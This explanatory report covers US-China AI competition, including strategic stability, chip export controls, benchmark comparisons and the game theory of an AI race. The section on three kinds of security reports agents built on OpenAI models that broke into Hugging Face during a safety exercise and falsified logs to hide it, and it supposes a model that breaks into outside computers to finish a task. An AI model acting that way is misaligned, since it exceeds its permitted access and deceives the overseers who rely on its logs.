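# Competition and Cooperation between the United States and China on AI, and the Priority of Development over Security

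## What are the United States and China competing for, and what do security and strategic stability mean?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of national power. Their companies compete to build the most capable systems, while the two states compete over the chips those systems need and over who will sell AI to the rest of the world. They also share some dangers. An AI system that breaks into computer networks without orders can do harm in either country, whoever built it, and a military crisis accelerated by AI would threaten both. Officials from the two sides have met a few times since 2024 to discuss these dangers, but both governments have mostly put developing AI ahead of measures to restrain it.

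### The stakes

In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan. Under the plan, China was to draw level with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs over the next five years and be a world leader by 2030. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a think-tank report from Donald Trump's first term, describes how the plan alarmed people in Washington, who were not used to another country announcing that it meant to overtake theirs.

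The United States and China were competing partly for economic gain. Brookings cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with 70 percent of that, about $11 trillion, going to the two countries. The forecast is old, so it is better evidence of what people believed than of what AI is worth. They were also competing for military power. Both were investing in AI for weapons and for decisions that machines would make with little human involvement, and Chinese official talk of "military-civil fusion", the pooling of civilian and military technology, added to American unease. They were competing over technical standards as well, because a country whose equipment spreads first tends to set the rules that later equipment must follow. With 5G mobile networks in mind, Brookings saw a risk that the Americas, Europe and Australia would end up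 using US technology, while Asia, Africa and the Middle East would use Chinese technology.

These stakes differ in how far one country's gain is the other's loss. Both economies can grow at once, but military advantage is relative. Standards fall somewhere between the two.

Some American officials describe a much larger stake. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). This resembles what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, though it is not clear that Bessent meant anything so exact. Chinese officials use softer language in public and ask for respect for their country's "right to development", but Sheng (2025) of the University of Hong Kong writes in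 *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?* that both sides see control of AI as a way to reshape the global order. If a decisive advantage is within reach, second place is worth very little, and almost any risk taken to avoid it can look reasonable. Otherwise, the runner-up loses sales and influence but can still compete the next year.

### The technology

In practice the contest is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. These models write software, analyse documents and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A developer trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well on enormous amounts of data. Training the model and running it for users both require computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in operations (FLOP) or, more loosely, in chips. Compute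 became the main target of US export controls because it depends on chips that only a few factories can make.

Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall a published model, and a user with some skill can remove its safeguards through further training.

In AI research, "superintelligence" means a system far beyond human ability, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) as its name for AI. When the two governments agreed on talks in September 2026, the American text called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text called the same talks an "AI Dialogue", according to the quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

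### Three kinds of security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", which in English usually refers to preventing accidents, and "security", which usually refers to protection against people who mean harm. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an English account of their meeting in Shenzhen that November, reports that President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to guard against the "safety risks" of AI. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* gives the same remark in Romanian as "security risks". Either translation is defensible if the original word was *anquan*.

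Applied to AI, *anquan* can refer to accidents, including loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop them. At least an early sign of this came in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise, and falsified logs in a way that hid their activity, according to Reuters reporting summarised in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. *Anquan* can also refer to protection against misuse by third parties, such as a criminal gang that uses a model to attack a hospital's computers. It can also mean protection from the rival state's armed forces, spies and economic pressure.

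The two governments have been able to discuss accidents and misuse. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had talked about a formal mechanism for risks such as rogue agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Both have reason to cooperate on these risks, because if Chinese engineers find a reliable way to keep agents inside their test environment, Americans are safer too. Protection from each other is harder to share, because an American lead reassures Washington but worries Beijing. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest American risk on AI, according to Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026).

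The same policy can therefore increase security against a rival while reducing security against accidents and misuse. Suppose an American company has trained a new model and plans to test it for six months, but officials who believe that a Chinese competitor is eight months behind persuade the company to release it after two. US agencies, soldiers and firms get the model four months sooner, and foreign customers adopt it before a Chinese alternative exists. These gains help protect the United States from China. But testers lose four months in which they might have found that the model breaks into outside computers to finish a hard task when left alone, or that a criminal can talk it out of its safeguards. If the company publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw the model when such a problem is discovered later.

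Real policy follows this pattern, though rarely so neatly. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump agreed at the September summit to a channel through which each government would alert the other to serious AI incidents, but also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Putting leadership first does not necessarily cause more accidents. Some dangerous faults only appear when a system is in use, and a developer that is far enough ahead can use part of its lead for testing, though someone has to choose to do so.

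This complicates the phrase "development over security". Officials who fear the rival most see faster development as a security policy. They give lower priority to protection against accidents and misuse, and a government can do that while sincerely believing that it puts security first.

### Strategic stability between nuclear powers

In nuclear theory, strategic stability means that no state gains by striking first or by rushing to build more arms.

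Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first in a crisis. It depends more on what would survive an attack than on who has the larger force. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in fixed silos, and destroying one silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys 50 silos and has nothing left against the other 50 missiles. If each missile carries ten warheads, an attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. Each state then has a strong reason to fire first, even if their forces are equal and neither wants a war. Submarines and mobile launchers remove most of that reason because they are hard to find.

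Arms-race stability means neither side feels pressure to outbuild the other in peacetime. Missile defences are the usual example of what upsets it. If one state builds a shield that can stop 200 warheads, its rival needs 200 more to pose the same threat, and the first state then sees its rival rapidly adding warheads.

A single development can strengthen one part of strategic stability and weaken the other. China has an estimated 600 nuclear warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026), which reports that experts warn of both an arms race and crisis escalation. If the new weapons are hard to destroy, the United States is less likely to be able to disarm China in a first strike, and both sides have less reason to strike early. But the same growth gives the United States a reason to build more weapons of its own.

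The number of major nuclear powers also affects strategic stability. In *Navigating Multipolarity*, van der Horst and Niu argue that the classical approach to arms control is poorly suited to the present, partly because it dates from a world with two dominant nuclear powers. An American force large enough to deter Russia and China together will look excessive to each of them. New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 and never covered China. An analysis in Asia Times points out that no binding arrangement exists for verifying Chinese forces either.

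### The diplomatic formula

Trump and Xi have used the same term in a quite different setting. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, they agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The two governments repeated this wording in Washington in September and added "respect". According to the Chinese account, they agreed in Shenzhen in November to draw up an action plan for this relationship.

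Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained what China means by strategic stability in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He said that cooperation should be the mainstay of the relationship, competition should stay within proper limits, differences should be manageable, and both sides should be able to expect peace. His "bottom line" was that each side must respect the other's core interests and abide by the three joint communiqués, which underpin relations between Washington and Beijing and deal largely with Taiwan. Trump told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" and got a very positive response, but Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, found no mention of nuclear arms control in Wang's statement and judged that the formula concerns politics and economics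 as much as the military balance.

The two governments also do not quite agree on what "strategic stability" means politically. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, compared their accounts of the summit and concluded that Washington wants economic calm, while Beijing wants political caution, above all over Taiwan, which the White House text does not mention. An earlier case suggests that such wording may not be a sign of warm relations. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, China and the European Union announced a "long-term, stable, and constructive partnership" in 1998, while they were still recovering from an estrangement, and those adjectives disappeared as relations improved.

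An agreement can therefore improve stability in one sense but not in the other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the two governments reached consensus in September on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. That gives both sides something to lose from a quarrel but does not change their missile deployments. A deal to announce missile tests in advance would make a radar crew less likely to mistake a test for an attack, but it would not settle disputes over tariffs or Taiwan.

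The two senses sometimes conflict. According to Davenport, China broke off talks on reducing nuclear risks in July 2024, citing US arms sales to Taiwan. Under the nuclear definition this makes little sense, because such talks matter most when relations are bad. But it fits Wang's definition, under which respect for core interests comes first and the arms sales violate that respect. The two senses also conflict over China's nuclear build-up. *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe*, an essay reposted from Foreign Affairs, says Beijing believes that a stronger arsenal will steady relations by making American officials treat China as a peer. The essay itself argues that China's refusal of arms control and transparency undermines stability.

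The formula may still help reduce nuclear danger. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Building a Relationship Based on Strategic Stability*, point out that the phrase began as a term for preventing war between nuclear powers, and they read its new use as a commitment to use regular communication to keep crises from escalating. Countries on good terms have fewer crises, so they less often have to consider who would gain by striking first. This seems right, but good relations offer little help once a crisis begins, when surviving forces and working telephone lines matter most. The incident channel might eventually help both to prevent crises and to manage them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that word of an AI incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

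### The security dilemma

Much of this reflects the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival less secure and prompt a response, even if neither is aggressive. Brookings feared that AI would sharpen the dilemma between the United States and China because each government would take control of its innovators and limit transparency to gain an edge, leaving each knowing less about what the other was building. Export controls can also feed the dilemma. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected within days, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). American officials can see such a rule as a precaution, while Chinese officials can see it as an attempt to hold their country back.

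The idea applies only to two states that would both settle for being safe. If one of them seeks dominance, its rival is right to be afraid, and reassurance will not remove that fear. The two situations can look much the same from outside.

### Timeline

- July 2017: China publishes its plan to become a global leader in AI by 2030.
- November 2023: Xi and President Joe Biden agree to open government talks on AI, as Sheng recounts.
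- 14 May 2024: The first round of those talks takes place in Geneva.
- July 2024: China breaks off nuclear risk reduction talks over US arms sales to Taiwan.
- 5 February 2026: New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expires.
- 14–15 May 2026: Trump and Xi adopt the "strategic stability" formula in Beijing.
- 25 September 2026: The White House announces the SI Dialogue and the incident channel.
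- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by China's account, agree to draw up an action plan.

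## How large is the American lead, and do export controls preserve it?

After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States led China in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most public comparisons of American and Chinese models put the lead between four and nine months. The American lead in computing power is probably much larger, but Chinese models are gaining users quickly. Since 2022 Washington has tried to protect its lead mainly by restricting China's access to chips, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

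### Model capability

Evaluators measure a lead in months by scoring many models on the same tests and finding when an American model first reached the score of the best Chinese one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, it performed similarly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. CAISI had tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

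The research organisation Epoch AI has data covering a longer period. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score, and every frontier model on the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. That comparison ends in December 2025, but Epoch later found a gap of six or seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The lag has apparently changed little in three years.

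Trump's "at least a year" is therefore within the range of past figures but above all of these figures for 2026. He did not say what he was measuring. He may have been counting models that American companies had built but not released, which outside evaluators usually cannot test. But Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so it is hard to say whether including them all would raise or lower the estimate.

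Other figures suggest the lead is very small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and Caixin Global (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7 percent. In October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record" (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

A gap in percent depends heavily on how hard the tests are. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three American models show this well (scores in percent):

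| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in public code) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
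| ExploitBench (attacking a browser component) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so it can hardly distinguish them. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scores almost twice as high as GLM-5.2. An average that includes many easy tests will show near-parity even if one model is far better at difficult work. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot have trained on its answers. CAISI is part of the US government and could have an interest in reporting a large lead, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores, which makes a rigged comparison less likely.

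In July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, many people concluded that the American lead had gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding on Arena, an evaluation site. It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking while costing 40 percent less. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI".

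A week after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published much weaker results for Kimi K3 on cyber tasks in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Each model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 didn't gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. These results are preliminary and cover few tests. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had also fallen from third to ninth in the overall ranking of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Fedasiuk's case on general rankings was reasonable in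 July but held for only weeks.

A country well behind the frontier can still have models that do serious damage. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated cyberattack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help once someone had directed it to them and given it initial access.

People often confuse the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones with China's lag behind the United States, because the best-known Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. According to The Decoder, UK AISI put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, the open lag would fall to zero, but China's lag would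 not change. If a Chinese company kept its best model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025, the open lag could overstate China's. The two lags may well be close this year, since CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at its release, but this depends on which models companies choose to publish.

Months are a rough measure of the lead because the frontier advances in jumps. The four-month lag corresponds to eight points on the ECI. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. The same gap can therefore equal four months or seven, depending on when the last jump happened.

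### Compute, chips and adoption

The American lead looks far larger in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) to train Grok 4, about 33 times as much as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10²⁵) and about 140 times as much as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3.1 (3.6 × 10²⁴). Grok 4 is an extreme case, however. OpenAI used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, only about four times as much as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Epoch labels its estimates for Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 as speculative.

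More training compute does not always produce a better model. Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have almost the same ECI score (138.7 and 138.5), though xAI used nearly 100 times as much compute to train Grok 3. DeepSeek released its model half a year later and used better methods, some of which it may have learned from American models. Still, xAI's compute advantage evidently gave it a lead of only a few months in this case. Companies also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, and these estimates don't include that compute.

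Chinese companies' behavior suggests that they cannot get enough good chips at home. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with 2027 as the target. Other large Chinese technology companies still rely heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, to train their main models. Restrictions by the United States and its allies have also kept China from buying the most advanced chip-making machines.

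Chinese companies' best prospects are in adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek trailed American developers in both performance and adoption, but that its products were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. Singh reports that small and medium-sized American businesses now use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap. But the Chinese developer Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, and anyone can run its open models without paying it. Free downloads still count as much as sales, though, if the contest is over whose technology other countries build on.

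### How the controls work

Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain buyers. The controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted advanced chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). For the most advanced chips, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses a licence unless the applicant can show a good reason to grant one. The US government also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The rules would achieve little without that claim, because Nvidia has its best chips made in Taiwan.

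BIS defines "advanced" chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

Chip companies respond to such limits by designing products just below them, as Nvidia did with the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again.

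Washington loosened its export controls further in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau, up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter must show, among other things, that the sale will not leave American customers short, and independent testers in the United States must check the chips. The rule also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States.

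The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. It sorted countries into three groups, a system that Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares to wartime rationing. Close allies had almost unrestricted access to chips, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under arms embargoes had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland, faced national caps. The rule also covered the weights of some AI models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

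### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The export controls did not clearly stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. In October 2023, BIS barred the export of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. As The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that rented time on it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the world's ten largest importers of AI chips.

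The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A week before the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid a controversy involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule's drafting, which is unusual for a Commerce Department agency to announce.

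The rule applies to whoever supplies the chips. Suppose a data centre in Japan wants to buy 5,000 H100s and rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The seller needs a licence if it knows about the plan, because the rented part exceeds 12 million TPP. If the data centre refuses to tell the seller who its customers are, BIS presumes that the seller knows, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the data centre buys the chips for Japanese customers and switches to the Chinese company a year later, it needs permission for the change. The rule also covers a Japanese firm that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, and it makes no exception for data centres run by American companies.

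The same applies to customers from Macau and from Russia, Iran and the other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports its shipments monthly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), shipments to the United Arab Emirates also require a licence, with an exception for preapproved entities. The rule formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and its control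 on model weights.

BIS may have trouble defending the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its authority, and that it had asked Congress for a law extending that authority. Congress has not passed it. BIS also maintains that some earlier rentals were already illegal, a position that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

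### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold is equal to 12,000,000 / 15,824, or about 758 H100 chips. Together they can perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at 16 bits. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 percent of the maximum is a fair assumption, and 90 days have about 7.8 million seconds:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is roughly 1/200 of the estimate for Grok 4, so nobody will train a frontier model like Grok 4 in three months on capacity below the threshold. But it is almost two-thirds of the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.1, so a Chinese company could repeat that training run in about 140 days without exceeding the threshold. Using 8-bit numbers would make the run faster, since halving the bits doubles the operations for the same TPP.

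WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much as a low-volume order without a licence. It is low for a commercial data centre, which can easily have thousands of chips. BIS adds up the capacity within one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company might, in theory, get around the threshold by renting perhaps 700 chips in each of five unconnected data centres. It could not easily train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could run five separate experiments or serve customers.

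BIS will review applications for rentals above the threshold case by case, whereas it still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to buy the most advanced chips.

### Do the controls preserve the lead?

Nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have built with all the chips they wanted. One would expect a steady lag of about seven months if the controls were holding China back, but also if Chinese companies copied each American advance after a few months, whatever chips they had.

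The best evidence that compute limits Chinese laboratories is the effort they make to get it. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was among the top cloud customers of Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. These companies would have had less reason to seek compute abroad if they could have bought the same chips at home.

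The same evidence shows how much computing the controls let through. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh. If the new rule stopped all of it, China would lose a quarter of its capacity now and add capacity more slowly next year. That loss seems modest beside a 33-fold difference between training runs, but it could do disproportionate harm because rented chips are probably among the best that Chinese laboratories can use.

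Some chips also reach China illegally. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia were sent on elsewhere. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. Even if he is right, this would not prove smuggling, because the companies may have rented the chips abroad.

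Legal sales seem to matter much less. Ten months after the US government moved to allow sales of H200s to China, Singh wrote that Nvidia had lost access to the Chinese market, which suggests that the change led to few orders.

Chip controls do even less about distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, but far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models through "malicious" and targeted distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

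The dispute is hard to settle from outside, because a distilled model and an independently trained one can give much the same answers. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak cyber results. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a developer who copied their answers would collect many examples of good web design and few of working exploits. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into cyber training.

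If distillation explains much of China's progress, American companies can protect their lead by guarding their models' answers as well as denying China chips. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers increasingly hide the step-by-step reasoning most useful to a copier. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with these measures.

In late November there were signs that export controls were working. Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and data centres in the region had unused capacity. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware suggested that China's lag could grow to nine months, up from three to six.

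Part of that growth comes from changes in what was measured and how. Mozilla's three-to-six-month estimate was for open-weight models, while the nine-month figure is for Chinese models. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its tests, which lowered Chinese scores somewhat. A rule that took effect on 19 November can hardly explain the quality of models that companies had finished training before then, though data centres may have turned Chinese customers away earlier, when the Megaspeed investigations became public.

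Export controls probably slow Chinese laboratories, but it is unclear by how many months. It is also unclear how large a lead would satisfy Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people there and got no clear answer. She concludes that fear of losing shapes their view of the gap more than the benchmarks do.

### China's countermeasures

China can also restrict exports of materials that American industry needs. In 2025, it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and supplies to the United States and other countries fell. The two governments later agreed on a trade truce, but in September 2026 the White House was still pressing for shipments to "return to appropriate levels", according to CBS News.

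Beijing has also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and defence, to the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, days after the remote-access rule came into force. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the rule if the two sides could not reach an agreement. Reimposing the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce, which is up for renewal on 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expected Beijing to try to negotiate first.

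The threat may already have weakened the chip controls. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he could understand both sides.

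## Why might two states race when both would be safer if neither did?

Two governments may race to build powerful AI even if neither plans to attack the other and both know that hurrying makes a disaster more likely. Each worries about what will happen if it holds back and its rival does not. Whether this worry justifies racing depends mostly on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is. Several papers since 2024 argue that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that even a purely selfish government should avoid it. Their reasoning is mostly sound, but it depends on leaders believing several things that many of them probably don't.

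### Racing without malice

States often care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. Suppose an agreement on AI would make the United States 3 percent richer and China 6 percent richer. Both would be better off, but an American official who expects China to spend its larger gain on missiles may still refuse to sign. The same official would hardly mind if the country gaining 6 percent were Canada. Scholars of the realist school of international relations see this concern as a major obstacle to cooperation between rivals.

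The security dilemma is especially hard to escape with AI because the technology is hard to measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI systems like planes or missiles, and that tests of their abilities are imprecise. Two governments can look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead. A government that believes it is behind will hurry, even if it only wants to be safe.

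A government can order every company in its country to slow down at the same time, so that none loses business to a less careful competitor. No authority can order both the United States and China to slow down. If the United States paused and then found that China had secretly continued, the United States could impose sanctions or resume its own work, but it would already have lost time.

Civil and military uses of AI are also hard to separate. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software for engineers to fix can also find flaws for an army to attack. A government that gives up the military capability may therefore have to give up a commercial product too, and its rival cannot easily tell whether a data centre is being used for civil or military work.

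*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), by contrast, claims that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated with the economy, so states could ban it without banning civilian AI. This is hard to reconcile with current practice, in which companies sell access to their most capable models and build them in commercial data centres. The claim would be more convincing if a government moved the work into a separate state project, like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

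### A worked example

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Two equally capable states each decide whether to race or hold back. If neither races, nothing changes and both get 0. If only one races, it wins and gains 10, while the other loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 0 on average before counting any disaster. A disaster takes a further 100 from each state, whoever caused it. It happens with probability q if one state races and p if both do.

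A state that races alone therefore expects a payoff of 10 − 100q. A state that holds back while its rival races expects −10 − 100q. If both race, each expects −100p.

| Risk of disaster if one races (q) / both race (p) | Neither races | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 0 | 5 | −15 | −10 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 15% / 20% | 0 | −5 | −25 | −20 | Stag Hunt |
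| 15% / 30% | 0 | −5 | −25 | −30 | Restraint is best |

At 5 and 10 percent, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −10 instead of −15 if the rival races. So both states race and get −10 each, although both would get 0 if neither raced. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. A promise to hold back is not enough to solve it, because each state gains by breaking the promise.

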